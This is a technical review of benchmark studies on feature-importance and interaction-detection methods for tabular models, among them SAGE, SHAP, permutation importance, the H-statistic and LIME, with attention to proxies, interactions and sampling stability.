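Yasenov and Adams-Cohen trained six learners on these data. Three were versions of gradient-boosted trees (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), one was the elastic net, and two were tabular foundation models (TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2), which are pretrained networks that use the training rows as context instead of fitting new parameters. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen scored the variables with SAGE and with leave-one-out refitting, which retrains the model without one variable and measures how much the error rises.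 Running SAGE with 50 variables took too much computation, so its results cover only the ten-variable scenarios.

The table shows the averages for the products-only function. The last column gives the prediction error beyond the noise, as a share of the outcome's variance. The values in the last two columns are averages over scenarios with 10 and 50 variables.

| Learner | SAGE, F1 | SAGE, rank correlation | Leave-one-out, F1 | Excess error |
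|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 0.956 | 0.739 | 0.819 | 0.217 |
| CatBoost | 0.953 | 0.699 | 0.829 | 0.401 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.948 | 0.719 | 0.815 | 0.265 |
| LightGBM | 0.923 | 0.676 | 0.805 | 0.524 |
| XGBoost | 0.889 | 0.590 | 0.789 | 0.550 |
| Elastic net | 0.362 | −0.012 | 0.365 | 0.808 |

SAGE found nearly all the right variables with four of the five flexible learners and did slightly worse with XGBoost. For SAGE's F1 score, a variable is right if its Shapley importance is above zero. The proxy meets this condition whenever it is correlated with B, so three or four of the ten variables are right, and guessing would give an F1 score of about 0.37.

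SAGE's score of 0.362 for the elastic net is no better than guessing because the elastic net learned nothing about the product. Its excess error was 0.808. A model that always predicted the average would have an excess error of 0.8, since the signal makes up 80% of the outcome's variance.

The rank correlations look much worse than the F1 scores, partly because they cover only four variables (A, A′, B and Q). A and A′ tie in the true ranking, which limits the correlation to 0.95. If SAGE swaps B with A, the correlation falls to 0.63. One such swap in about two thirds of the runs would produce an average of 0.74. SAGE also gave 12% of its total score to variables of zero importance with TabPFN-3 and 20% with LightGBM.

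These conditions favour SAGE. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen filled in unknown values from the true distribution of the inputs, which nobody has outside a simulation. The results don't show how well SAGE would do with an estimated distribution, or with five products among 50 variables.

Leave-one-out refitting has lower F1 scores, but its averages include the harder 50-variable scenarios, so the table doesn't show that SAGE is the better method. The effects that leave-one-out refitting has to detect are also smaller when redundant variables are strongly correlated. With 1,000 rows, 50 variables and a correlation of 0.9, its F1 was 0.67 for TabPFN-3 and 0.57 for TabICLv2, against an average of 0.75 for the boosted trees. The foundation models predict products more accurately on average, so the most accurate model doesn't always give the best list of variables.

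#### Refitting with one variable at a time

The third method in the study trains a model on each variable alone and compares its error with that of a constant prediction. It works well on additive functions. On the nonlinear additive function, F1 was 0.94 for TabPFN-3, 0.91 for TabICLv2 and between 0.77 and 0.85 for the boosted trees.

Every correct score is zero for the products-only function, so Yasenov and Adams-Cohen summed the absolute scores and divided by the outcome's variance. TabPFN-3 came close to the ideal result of 0, with 0.07, but the boosted trees ranged from 1.7 to 6.5.

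Such large scores probably come from overfitting, though an analyst might mistake them for real effects. The study chose the number of trees and other settings for the full set of variables, then reused them for models with one variable. Such a model can predict worse than a constant, which produces a negative score. Tuning each model separately might reduce the problem, but it could not make the method find the product.

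### Why SHAP gave proxies credit on Friedman's function

Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, criticise Shapley-based measures for giving importance to variables that are not in the formula. They tested this on Friedman's function, which uses x1 to x5, and they call the unused variables x6 to x10 inactive. However, each unused variable has a correlation of about 0.9 with one of the active variables, so these are proxies rather than null variables.

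In one benchmark, researchers trained XGBoost on 100 rows, averaged the absolute SHAP values over the same rows, and repeated this on 30 datasets. SHAP gave x6 to x10 nonzero scores, while the researchers' own measure, PRIME, gave them zero most of the time.

To explain the problem, Cho and Joseph use a model whose output equals X1, and a proxy X2 that has correlation ρ with X1. The Shapley effect of X2 is ρ²/2, or 0.405 when ρ is 0.9, even though the model doesn't use X2. This calculation is correct for Shapley effects, but it doesn't explain the SHAP scores.

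*Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2018) gives the SHAP formula with marginal replacement. Under this formula, a variable that the model doesn't use scores exactly zero, however strongly it is correlated with other variables.

Cho and Joseph used a slightly different version called tree-path-dependent SHAP. It follows the branches of each tree and, at a split on an unknown variable, averages the two branches, weighted by the number of training rows in each. A variable that no tree splits on does not affect this calculation, so it also gets exactly zero.

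The proxies had nonzero scores, so the fitted trees must have split on them, although Cho and Joseph don't report which variables the trees used. Such splits are to be expected in a sample of only 100 rows, where a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 will sometimes offer a slightly better split than the active variable. Each model had at least 200 trees in which this could happen.

The SHAP values thus correctly reflected the model's reliance on the proxies, and the mismatch with the true function originated in the model. The exact size of those values is less certain, because the path-dependent version of SHAP can shift credit between correlated variables when the trees use both.

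If the credit comes from imperfect trees rather than from the definition, it should shrink with more data as the model learns to ignore the proxies. Cho and Joseph ran SHAP on this function only with 100 rows, but they estimated Shapley effects with up to 500. The five proxies received 39% of the total with 100 rows and 38% with 500. Both are close to the exact value of 37%, so the definition explains the credit that the proxies receive from Shapley effects.

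A nonzero score for a proxy harms a ranking only if it exceeds the score of an active variable. With Shapley effects, this happens even when they are calculated exactly. In Friedman's function, x4 alone accounts for 35% of the variance. Its proxy can predict about 80% of that part, and the Shapley value gives the proxy half of what it can predict, or 14% of the total variance. That is more than the active variables x3 and x5 get, which is at most 9% and about 5%. Exact Shapley effects would therefore fail a test that requires x1 to x5 to be the top five. Exact marginal SHAP on the true function would meet that requirement, because it gives every proxy a score of zero.

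#### What PRIME does instead

PRIME estimates proportional marginal effects. Like the Shapley value, these average a variable's contribution over the orders in which variables can join, but they weight the orders unequally so that a variable that adds nothing to the others gets zero. Cho and Joseph illustrate the difference with X1 + X2 + 0.001·X3, where X1 and X3 have a correlation of 0.9. The Shapley effect of X3 is 0.20, while its proportional marginal effect is 0.0000005. This is useful to someone who wants to exclude proxies, but it means PRIME succeeds on the proxies partly because its measure is defined to give them little or no importance.

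PRIME would have trouble with a pure interaction. Before dividing up the variance, it selects variables by starting from a linear regression and adding one variable at a time, as long as each addition clearly improves the prediction. If the output is x1·x2 and the inputs are independent and centred on zero, the regression detects neither variable, and adding either one alone doesn't improve the prediction. The search would therefore usually stop before finding either. Cho and Joseph's proof that the search finds every active variable assumes this doesn't happen. Tests on Friedman's function can't reveal the weakness, because interactions supply only about 8% of its variance.

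### Permutation importance and SHAP on genetic data

Permutation importance is an older alternative to the Shapley methods. It shuffles the values of one variable and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. It handles interactions differently from any Shapley method. One example is the function x1·x2 + 0.8·x3, with independent standard normal inputs, a perfect model and squared error.

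| Measure | x1 and x2, each | x3 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 2.00 | 1.28 | x1 and x2 |
| Shapley effects | 0.50 | 0.64 | x3 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.32 | 0.64 | x3 |

Shuffling either x1 or x2 destroys the whole product, so permutation importance counts the full interaction for both variables. The Shapley methods give each variable half of the interaction. The rankings are therefore opposite, even though none of the three measures is wrong.

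This matters for an early comparison on interacting variables. Orlenko and Moore (2021), in *A comparison of methods for interpreting random forest models of genetic association*, simulated datasets with five genetic variants, each with the value 0, 1 or 2, and a yes-or-no disease outcome. They didn't write the formulas themselves. Their software started with random formulas and repeatedly altered and recombined the best ones, looking for strong interactions. For two variants X and Y and an outcome Z, it measured interaction as

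I(X, Y; Z) − I(X; Z) − I(Y; Z),

where I is the information that the variants give about the outcome. The result is large when two variants together say much more than they do separately.

Orlenko and Moore produced 100 datasets for each of eight settings, which differed in the number of rows, the share of cases and whether the interactions involved two or three variants. They trained a random forest on each dataset and compared permutation importance, average SHAP values and the forest's built-in importance, the split-based score that Ayad and colleagues also reported for their trees. The table shows how often each method put the correct variant in each of the first three places, with 10,000 rows and equal numbers of cases and controls. Random guessing would put the correct variant in a given place 20% of the time.

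| Interactions | Place | Permutation | SHAP | Built-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way | first | 83% | 75% | 39% |
| Two-way | second | 83% | 75% | 39% |
| Two-way | third | 81% | 81% | 79% |
| Three-way | first | 86% | 76% | 19% |
| Three-way | second | 75% | 56% | 34% |
| Three-way | third | 85% | 70% | 22% |

Orlenko and Moore conclude that permutation importance ranks interacting variables more precisely than SHAP, but their reference ranking gave permutation importance an advantage. They measured a variant's true importance by shuffling its values, reapplying the formula that generated the outcomes, and counting how many outcomes changed. The forests classified almost perfectly in most datasets, so shuffling a variant in the forest was nearly the same as shuffling it in the formula. SHAP was compared against the same ranking, although it defines importance differently.

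Near ties also make the exact places less meaningful. In the two-way datasets, the two interacting variants usually had effects of about the same size, so the order of first and second place often depended on a very small difference. The lower places are even less meaningful, because in most datasets at least one variant had no effect at all. The match rate for last place fell to between 3% and 5% in several settings, well below the rate expected from guessing. This suggests that the rate reflects how ties at zero were handled more than the quality of any method.

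All three methods did well at the simpler task of finding the interacting variants. Orlenko and Moore report that SHAP and built-in importance generally ranked the interacting pair or trio at the top, even when they got the order within it wrong. The study is therefore weak evidence against SHAP, but stronger evidence against using built-in importance to order interacting variables. With three-way interactions, built-in importance put the right variable first no more often than guessing would. As in a symmetric XOR, the variables lower in the tree get most of the credit.

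### Two interacting variables among two thousand

A genetic study may have thousands of variables rather than five. In *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods*, Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2024) kept 1,000 rows and added null variables, raising the total number of variables from as few as two to 2,048. In their ring function, the label is positive if two variables place a point inside a ring. In their XOR function, the label is positive if exactly one of two variables is above 0.5. A third function combines these two and has four active variables.

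They counted how many of the top p variables were active, where p is the number that were truly active, and averaged the result over all the sizes. The table gives some of the scores. Its last row follows from the numbers of variables.

| Method | Ring | XOR | Ring and XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in importance, random forest | 100% | 54.5% | 88.8% |
| Tree SHAP, same forest | 100% | 40.2% | 81.7% |
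| Sampled Shapley values, neural network | 33.3% | 55.3% | 32.9% |
| Permutation importance, neural network | 30.3% | 57.6% | 33.3% |
| LassoNet | 34.8% | 81.8% | 44.6% |
| Mutual information | 92.6% | 18.2% | 39.6% |
| Guessing | 18.2% | 18.2% | 20.0% |

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable by itself reduces uncertainty about the label. It easily found the important variables in the ring dataset, because each is informative alone, but did exactly as well as guessing on XOR. LassoNet, a neural network that removes variables during training, had the best XOR score and found both important variables every time in datasets with up to 512 variables.

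The forest has trouble with XOR because it builds each tree one split at a time, and a first split on either active variable gains nothing. Among hundreds of null variables, some will separate the labels slightly better by chance, so the tree splits on those instead. Passemiers and colleagues attribute the forest's weaker result to this procedure. Their neural networks failed because a network could fit the 1,000 training labels by chance, even with only 64 variables, all of them null. In both cases the explainers were applied to a model that had not learned the interaction properly.

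That can't account for the gap between Tree SHAP and built-in importance, since both scored the same forest. Passemiers and colleagues found built-in importance ahead of Tree SHAP by 14 percentage points on XOR, whereas Orlenko and Moore found it far behind SHAP. But Orlenko and Moore tested whether methods recovered the exact order of a few variables in an almost perfect model, while Passemiers and colleagues tested whether methods separated important variables from null ones in a much weaker model. Built-in importance may therefore be acceptable for a first selection of variables but unreliable for ranking them.

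Both studies are now of little use for choosing a model, because neither included the tabular foundation models that had the lowest error on products in 2026. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tested at most 50 variables. None of these benchmarks tested whether the newer models can find two interacting variables among 2,000.

### Whether a new sample gives the same variables

A ranking is of little use if slightly different data would produce a different one. Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, tested the stability of rankings on four synthetic datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. They drew 100 bootstrap samples (random samples of the rows with replacement) from each dataset and selected the top k variables in every sample, where k is the true number of relevant variables. A stability score of 1 means the selection never changed,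 and they regard scores above 0.75 as excellent.

They expected the result to depend on the number of events per variable, meaning the number of rows in the smaller class divided by the number of variables.

| Model | Events per variable | Shapley effects | SAGE | Mean absolute SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 5 | 0.81 | 0.74 | not tested |
| Logistic regression | 18 | 0.85 | 0.82 | not tested |
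| XGBoost | 100 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| XGBoost | 200 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.69 |

Shapley effects and SAGE became more stable with more events per variable, but mean absolute SHAP did not. A stable selection can still be wrong. With XGBoost at 100 events per variable, all three methods had stability scores above 0.7 but almost never selected exactly the right six variables. With logistic regression at 5 events per variable, a simple greedy selection had the highest stability score, 0.88, but no method consistently found the right set.

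At 200 events per variable, Shapley effects and SAGE selected the six correct variables in most samples, while mean absolute SHAP rarely did. The models separated the two classes perfectly in cross-validation, so poor predictions can't explain the difference. One possible reason is that mean absolute SHAP, unlike SAGE, doesn't use the true outcomes. That wouldn't explain why Shapley effects also did well, if Wallsberger and colleagues computed them from the model's output as they describe. Shapley effects may have done well because they measure variance, which gives more weight to variables with large effects in a few rows.

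The numbers of events per variable are not general thresholds. For logistic regression, Wallsberger and colleagues raised the number by cutting the variables from 53 to 14, which also left fewer irrelevant variables to select by mistake. For XGBoost, they raised it by making the classes more balanced. They didn't vary the strength of the interactions, and a pure interaction may take far more data to detect than these figures suggest.

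## Finding which pairs of variables interact

A method can rank single variables correctly without revealing whether they interact. For the function x1·x2, with independent inputs centred on zero, SHAP gives each variable a score of 0.75 in the row (3, 0.5). The additive function 0.25·x1 + 1.5·x2 has the same scores in that row and the same average output, zero.

| | x1·x2 | 0.25·x1 + 1.5·x2 |
|---|---|---|
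| SHAP scores of x1 and x2 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75, 0.75 |
| Output at (3, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Output at (0, 0.5) | 0 | 0.75 |
| Output at (−3, 0.5) | −1.5 | 0 |

Global scores have the same problem. With standard normal inputs, the mean absolute SHAP value of each variable is 0.32 in both x1·x2 and 0.4·x1 + 0.4·x2. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) points out that interactions with opposite signs can cancel within a Shapley value, so a variable that takes part in several interactions can score zero.

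Plotting a variable's scores for many rows against its values can show that it interacts with another variable. In the additive function, the points for x1 lie on a line, but in the product, they scatter because rows with the same x1 get different scores. Identifying the other variable requires a score for each pair.

### Shapley scores for pairs

The Shapley interaction index applies the four-corner test to the value function. For variables i and j and a subset S that contains neither, let

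Δij(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S).

This is how much the effect of learning i changes once j is known. The index is a weighted average over all subsets S of the other d − 2 variables:

Iij = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 2)! / (d − 1)! ] · Δij(S).

In the two-variable example, S can only be the empty set, so the index is 1.5 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.5 for the product and 1.5 − 0.75 − 0.75 + 0 = 0 for the additive function.

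Software reports this index in two forms. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) defines SHAP interaction values, which split Iij equally between the entries (i, j) and (j, i) of a table. For the product, each entry is 0.75. A variable's main effect is its SHAP score minus its interaction values, here 0.75 − 0.75 = 0.

The other form is k-SII, which Bordt and von Luxburg introduced as "n-Shapley values". It scores every group of up to k variables. With k = 2, the pair gets the full 1.5, and each variable gets its SHAP score minus half the sum of its pair scores, which is again 0. Both forms rank pairs identically, but their pair scores differ by a factor of two.

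Bordt and von Luxburg prove that k-SII with marginal replacement separates the effects exactly if no interaction involves more than k variables. Otherwise, k-SII spreads the effects of larger interactions over smaller groups of variables. For x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), with independent inputs centred on zero, k-SII with k = 2 gives each pair 0.5 and each variable −1/6, although the function contains only a three-way interaction.

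The right score for a pair also varies from row to row. For a term c·x1·x2 with independent inputs, Oh gives the local interaction as c·(x1 − μ1)·(x2 − μ2), where μ1 and μ2 are the means. It is zero whenever either variable equals its mean, even though the pair is in the formula.

### Friedman's H-statistic

The H-statistic gives each pair one global score. Friedman and Popescu introduced it in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008). It compares the partial dependence surface of two variables, PDjk, with their separate curves, PDj and PDk, after shifting all three to average zero:

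H²jk = Σ [PDjk − PDj − PDk]² / Σ PDjk²,

where the sums run over the data rows. H² is the share of the surface's variation that the two curves miss. For x1·x2 it is 1 if the independent inputs are centred on zero, and one seventh if they are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Dividing by the surface's variation can mislead when both variables are irrelevant, because the numerator and denominator are then both tiny and their ratio can be high by accident (*Supervised Machine Learning Techniques*, 2020). In an extreme example from *Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026), the true function is 10·x1 + x1·x2, each input is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the fitted model contains a small spurious term ε·x3·x4. The interacting pair, x1 and x2, has an H² of 1/101, while the irrelevant pair, x3 and x4, has an H² of 1 however small ε is.

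This also happens with ordinary fitted models. Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy fitted boosted trees to Friedman's function in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018). The H-statistic missed the true pair, x1 and x2, and was highest for the pairs x8 and x9, and x7 and x10, although none of these four variables is in the formula.

Gao and Sun tested how the division in H² affects its results on twelve functions with known interactions. On XGBoost models, H² ranked 48% of the true pairs in its top 15, compared with 87% for Tree SHAP's interaction scores and 88% for the numerator of H² alone. The numerator is part of Gao and Sun's method, but they calculated it on the same models and grids as H², so the division accounts for the difference between those two scores.

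### Counting correct pairs

Precision at k works for pairs as it does for variables. If k pairs truly interact, it is the share of the k highest-scoring pairs that are among them. (Pairwise rank agreement, despite its name, compares the order of two variables and does not detect interactions.)

Eight variables form 8 · 7/2 = 28 pairs, so if k of them interact, random guessing has an expected precision of k/28, which is 3.6% for one true pair and 10.7% for three. With 50 variables there are 1,225 pairs, and if only one interacts, a random guess will be correct less than once in a thousand tries.

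Some studies also report AUROC, the probability that a true pair scores higher than a null pair. AUROC can be high even when precision is poor. If the only true pair among 28 ranks second, AUROC is 26/27, or 0.96, but precision at 1 is zero.

### Oh's benchmark

Oh tested four methods, including Oh's own localized case-based feature importance, on eight functions. Each function has eight inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the inputs are independent in all but the last function.

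| Name | Function | Interacting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | x1 + 2·x2 + x3 − x4 | none |
| Pair | x1 + x2 + 5·x3·x4 | x3 and x4 |
| Suppressor | 2·x1 − 5·x1·x2 + x3 | x1 and x2 |
| Two pairs | 3·x1·x2 − 3·x3·x4 + x5 | x1 and x2, x3 and x4 |
| XOR | XOR of x1 and x2, plus 0.5·x3 | x1 and x2 |
| Three-way | 10·x1·x2·x3 | all pairs among x1, x2, x3 |
| Conditional | 4·x1·x2 if x5 > 0.5, otherwise x1 | all pairs among x1, x2, x5 |
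| Correlated | as Pair, with x1 and x3 correlated at 0.8 | x3 and x4 |

Oh first explained the true functions directly, so that any error would come from the explainer. Oh then trained a random forest, XGBoost and a neural network on 3,000 slightly noisy rows and explained their predictions for 20 new rows, repeating everything with five random seeds. Oh computed k-SII from all 256 subsets of the variables. Exact SHAP interaction values were also available for the tree models. *TreeSHAP-IQ*, the algorithm from *Beyond TreeSHAP* (2024), computes these values quickly.

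The table gives the average precision at k over the seven functions with interactions. Guessing would score about 0.06. The H-statistic produces only a global ranking, so its column is not directly comparable with the others.

| Model explained | k-SII | SHAP interaction values | Oh's method | H-statistic, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True function | 1.000 | not applicable | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Random forest | 0.944 | 0.906 | 0.891 | 1.000 |
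| XGBoost | 0.943 | 0.912 | 0.911 | 0.543 |
| Neural network | 0.948 | not applicable | 0.856 | 0.152 |

On fitted models, the two Shapley indices scored 0.91 to 0.95 and Oh's method scored 0.86 to 0.91. When Oh averaged the local scores over rows, all three local methods ranked the true pairs first for every function and model. These averaged scores are the fair comparison for the H-statistic, which did little better than guessing on the neural network.

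Oh's method calculates Δij only once per background row, with all the other variables at their values in the explained row. k-SII averages it over the 64 subsets of the other six variables. Oh found that most of the gap came from functions with several interactions, where sampling noise made weak true effects harder to detect. But noise may not be the whole explanation. On one of those functions, Two pairs, Oh used new background rows to repeat the explanations of a random forest. The standard deviation of the true pairs' scores was 27% of the mean for Oh's method, slightly less than the 31% for k-SII.

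Some of the remaining errors are hard to avoid, because the reference counts a pair as interacting in every row. In the Pair function, the exact interaction is 5·(x3 − 0.5)·(x4 − 0.5). In about 13% of rows, its magnitude is below 0.03 standard deviations of the output, which is roughly the largest score that k-SII gave a null pair on the tree models. In those rows, a null pair can score higher than the true one even if the model and the explainer are nearly right.

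The search is also easy with only eight variables. When Oh hid five interacting pairs among 200 variables, Tree SHAP's interaction scores found 74% of them and Oh's method found 61%. In Gao and Sun's test, SHAP-IQ, which approximates Shapley interactions for any model, ranked only 72% of the true pairs in its top 15. k-SII's near-perfect results used all 256 subsets of the eight variables, but one of Gao and Sun's functions has 30 variables and about a billion subsets, so those results may not hold for larger tables.

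### Substitution and gating

A pair's score gives the strength and sign of an interaction, but not how the two variables combine. Oh illustrates this with two functions of independent inputs, x1 and x2, spread evenly between 0 and 1. OR is 1 if at least one input exceeds 0.5, and AND is 1 only if both do. The example uses a row where both inputs are high for OR, and a row where x1 is high and x2 is low for AND.

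| | OR, both high | AND, only x1 high |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output, nothing known | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Only x1 known | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only x2 known | 1 | 0 |
| Both known | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley interaction | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| SHAP score of x1 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| SHAP score of x2 | 0.125 | −0.375 |

In the OR row, x2 substitutes for x1, since either is enough. In the AND row, x2 switches off the effect of x1. Yet x1 and the pair each have the same SHAP score in both rows, and only the score of x2 differs.

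Oh's method separates the two cases by measuring three effects for each variable. For x1 they are:

- Standalone effect, from learning x1 first: 0.25 in both rows.
- In-context effect, from learning x1 last: 0 in both rows.
- Effect of the rest, from learning everything except x1: +0.25 for OR and −0.25 for AND.

When the context weakens a variable's effect, Oh labels the variable "redundant" if the other variables reproduce at least half of the lost effect, and "gated" if they do not. The remaining labels are "amplified", "reversed", "standalone" (the effect is about the same with or without the context) and "inactive".

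Oh then checked the labels for x1 on fitted models, taking the correct answers from the formulas.

| Scores used | Overall accuracy | Gated | Redundant |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-SII scores of x1 and its pair | 0.49–0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Oh's method | 0.86–0.88 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| k-SII, plus the total score of the other variables | 0.88–0.91 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| k-SII, plus the sign of the partner's score | 0.91–0.94 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

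The zeros make k-SII look weaker than it is, because always choosing "gated" would get every gated case right. But no rule based on those two scores could separate the OR row from the AND row. The third row shows that the labels don't depend on Oh's way of estimating the effects. Oh reports this, along with the method's lower precision and longer running times, and concludes that the set of labels is the main contribution.

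Vuk, Ihlo and Behr (2025), in *Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest*, count an AND interaction as present in a row only if all its conditions hold there. They trained random forests on data with 20 variables, where the outcome was built from one AND term or the sum of two. Tree SHAP's interaction scores rarely ranked the terms that held in a row among the top ten, and the method they propose did better.

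Part of this failure follows from the definition of the Shapley interaction. In Vuk and colleagues' two-condition terms, each condition holds with probability 0.71. The exact interaction value is then 0.09 if both conditions hold, −0.21 if only one does and 0.50 if neither does. The value is closest to zero, and so most easily hidden by noise, in the rows where they count the interaction as present.

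### What LIME can offer

Standard LIME can't identify an interacting pair, because its linear model has one coefficient per variable and no product terms. Oh's pair tests did not include it. In the earlier example with four copies of the row (3, 0.5), LIME's linear model missed every output of x1·x2 by exactly 1.

*Can I trust you more?* (2018) proposes adding interaction terms to the local model to reduce such errors. If u and v are the changes in x1 and x2, adding a column for u·v makes the fit in the example exact. The column's coefficient is 1, which is how much the slope of x1 changes per unit of x2. This coefficient is the same in every row, while the Shapley interaction varies between rows and is 1.5 here.

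Adding every product quickly becomes impractical. Fifty variables would need 1,225 extra columns, and LIME makes only 5,000 copies by default, so an analyst would have to choose candidate pairs first. Shapley methods can use a similar approximation. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) links k-SII to the best approximation of the value function with terms for groups of up to k variables.

When LIME's local model has no product terms, a poor fit can be a sign of an interaction, but a curved effect of one variable also causes a poor fit. Comparing LIME's coefficients at two rows gives more specific evidence. For x1·x2, LIME without bins gives x1 a coefficient of 0.5 at (3, 0.5) and −0.5 at (3, −0.5). Only x2 differs between the rows, so the two variables must interact. The four-corner test can show the same thing with four model outputs and no explainer.

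## Sampling noise, settings and errors in the fitted model

An explainer can rank a null variable above an active one because of sampling noise, a poor choice of settings, or a fitted model that did not learn the true function. The benchmark score alone does not show which of these is the cause, but each can be tested separately.

| Cause | Test | Sign that this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling in the explainer | explain the same row of the same model again with new seeds | the ranking changes from run to run |
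| The user's settings | change one setting and average over several seeds | the average ranking changes |
| The fitted model | run the explainer on the true function | the error disappears |

It is best to measure the sampling noise first, because it is easily mistaken for the effect of a setting. If the explainer's ranking stays wrong on the true function under every reasonable setting, the reference ranking may be based on a different definition of importance.

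### How much sampling a ranking needs

LIME draws random copies of a row, and most SHAP software draws random subsets or orders of the variables, which can make the scores very noisy. In the earlier example of x1·x2 at (3, 0.5), with independent normal inputs that have mean 0 and variance 1, both SHAP scores are exactly 0.75. If we estimate them from random orders, using a new background row for each order, the individual contributions averaged for each score have a standard deviation of 2.4. After 100 orders, each estimate still has a standard error of 0.24.

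Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Provably Stable Rankings with SHAP and LIME*, calculate how many orders it takes to separate two neighbouring variables:

n = (t/Δ)² · (σ1² + σ2²),

where Δ is the gap between their scores, σ1² and σ2² are the variances of their single contributions, and t is the threshold of a statistical test, about 1.28 if a 20% risk of error is acceptable. Applying the formula to the product, with different means for x1, gives:

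| Mean of x1 | SHAP score of x1 | SHAP score of x2 | Orders needed for each variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | about 60 |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.775 | about 7,200 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | no number is enough |

If the gap in importance between two variables shrinks to a tenth, ranking them correctly takes more than a hundred times as much sampling, and no amount of sampling can order a true tie. The order of the active variables can therefore be expected to vary between runs in benchmarks that use symmetric functions such as XOR.

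### Sampling until the order is certified

Goldwasser and Hooker's algorithm, RankSHAP, uses this formula to allocate computation. (It is unrelated to the *RankSHAP* paper that scores rankings with NDCG.) The user chooses K, the number of top positions to certify, and α, the acceptable risk of error.

1. Estimate every variable's score from a modest number of random orders, 100 in the main experiments.
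2. Rank the variables and test neighbours from the top down: first against second, second against third, and so on to position K against K + 1.
3. At the first pair that is too close to call, calculate how many orders the two variables need and add a margin of about 10%. Discard their old samples and draw new ones.
4. Rank the variables again and repeat until all K tests pass or the computation reaches a limit.

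Step 3 discards the old samples because adding data until a test passes raises the risk of a false pass. When all K tests pass, the top K variables are in the right order with probability at least 1 − α. Getting the same order in a second run as well requires twice as many samples, because the second run has its own noise.

RankSHAP saves computation on the lower-ranked variables, most of which need only their initial 100 sampled orders. In an example with 30 variables from a breast-cancer dataset, RankSHAP got the top five wrong in 16% of runs, compared with 24% for Kernel SHAP and 80% for ordinary sampling of orders, while using no more computation than either.

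Variables' scores are often too close together to certify their ranking. For a neural network trained on German Credit, which has 20 variables, Goldwasser and Hooker could certify only one or two positions in the median row, depending on α. Their procedure for LIME generates copies until it is clear which variable enters the Lasso next. This certifies the order in which variables enter, which can differ from the order of their coefficients.

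These guarantees cover sampling error only. If the fitted model relies heavily on a proxy, RankSHAP will certify the proxy's high rank.

### Confidence intervals for global ranks

A global ranking also depends on which rows the researcher explains. In *Confident Feature Ranking*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2024) ranked seven variables in an XGBoost model of bike rentals by mean absolute SHAP value, using 1,000 random samples of 50 rows. One ranking appeared in 69.4% of the samples, and another, with working day and month swapped, appeared in 29.1%.

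Their remedy is to give each variable a range of possible ranks. For every pair of variables, they take the difference between the two absolute scores in each row and test whether its average is above or below zero. They then tighten the tests to keep the risk of even one false result below α. With rank 1 as the most important, the range follows by counting:

- best possible rank = 1 + the number of variables that clearly beat this one,
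- worst possible rank = the total number of variables − the number that this one clearly beats.

Suppose there are ten variables and x1 is clearly more important than the other nine. Its range of ranks is 1 to 1. If x2 and x3 are both clearly more important than the remaining seven, but neither is clearly more important than the other, each has a range of 2 to 3. With probability at least 1 − α, every range contains its variable's true rank. To find the top k, a reader can keep every variable whose range includes rank k or better, though this may leave more than k variables.

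Neuhof and Benjamini tested the method on Friedman's function, among others. The ranges contained all the true ranks almost every time, so they are probably wider than necessary. They narrowed as more rows were explained. The guarantee can fail when a few rows have extremely large scores, as happens when variables are multiplied together, so it needs checking in those cases.

The "true" rank here is the one the same fitted model would give with unlimited rows. A random forest trained on Friedman's function will have learned slightly different effects for x1 and x2. With enough rows, the method will separate the two variables, correctly for the forest, even though they tie in the formula. Neuhof and Benjamini also apply the method to retrained models, treating each model's global scores as one observation, so the ranges then include the uncertainty from training.

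### The background sample

SHAP scores can be noisy even if the software evaluates every subset of variables, because the background sample is random. For x1·x2 at (3, 0.5), the SHAP score of x1 minus that of x2 equals 3·b − 0.5·a, where a and b are the background averages of x1 and x2. Both averages are zero in the population, so the two scores tie. In a random background of 100 rows, each average is typically off by 0.1, which creates a gap of about 0.3 between the scores. Using 1,000 background rows reduces the gap to about 0.1.

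*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on real data by running Kernel SHAP five times on the same model, each time with a new background of 100 rows. For a neural network trained on a credit dataset with ten variables, the most important variable differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. The background is the likely cause, because a budget of 1,024 subsets is enough to cover every subset of ten variables. On two smaller datasets, the top variable stayed the same about 96% of the time. The Euclidean distance between the scores was below the study's random baseline in almost every comparison, so a measure based on size would not have revealed the changes in ranking.

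A common way to reduce the noise is to condense the training data into a few cluster centres and use those as the background. The scores then hardly change between runs, but they can differ from those given by the full training data. For a decision tree on the same credit data, Hwang and colleagues compared the top three variables from cluster centres and from random rows with those from the full background. The difference exceeded their random baseline in 89% of comparisons for cluster centres and 6% for random rows. Condensing the data changes the value function, so the scores estimate a slightly different quantity. Rerunning with new seeds cannot show this because the scores stay nearly the same.

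### The width of LIME's neighbourhood

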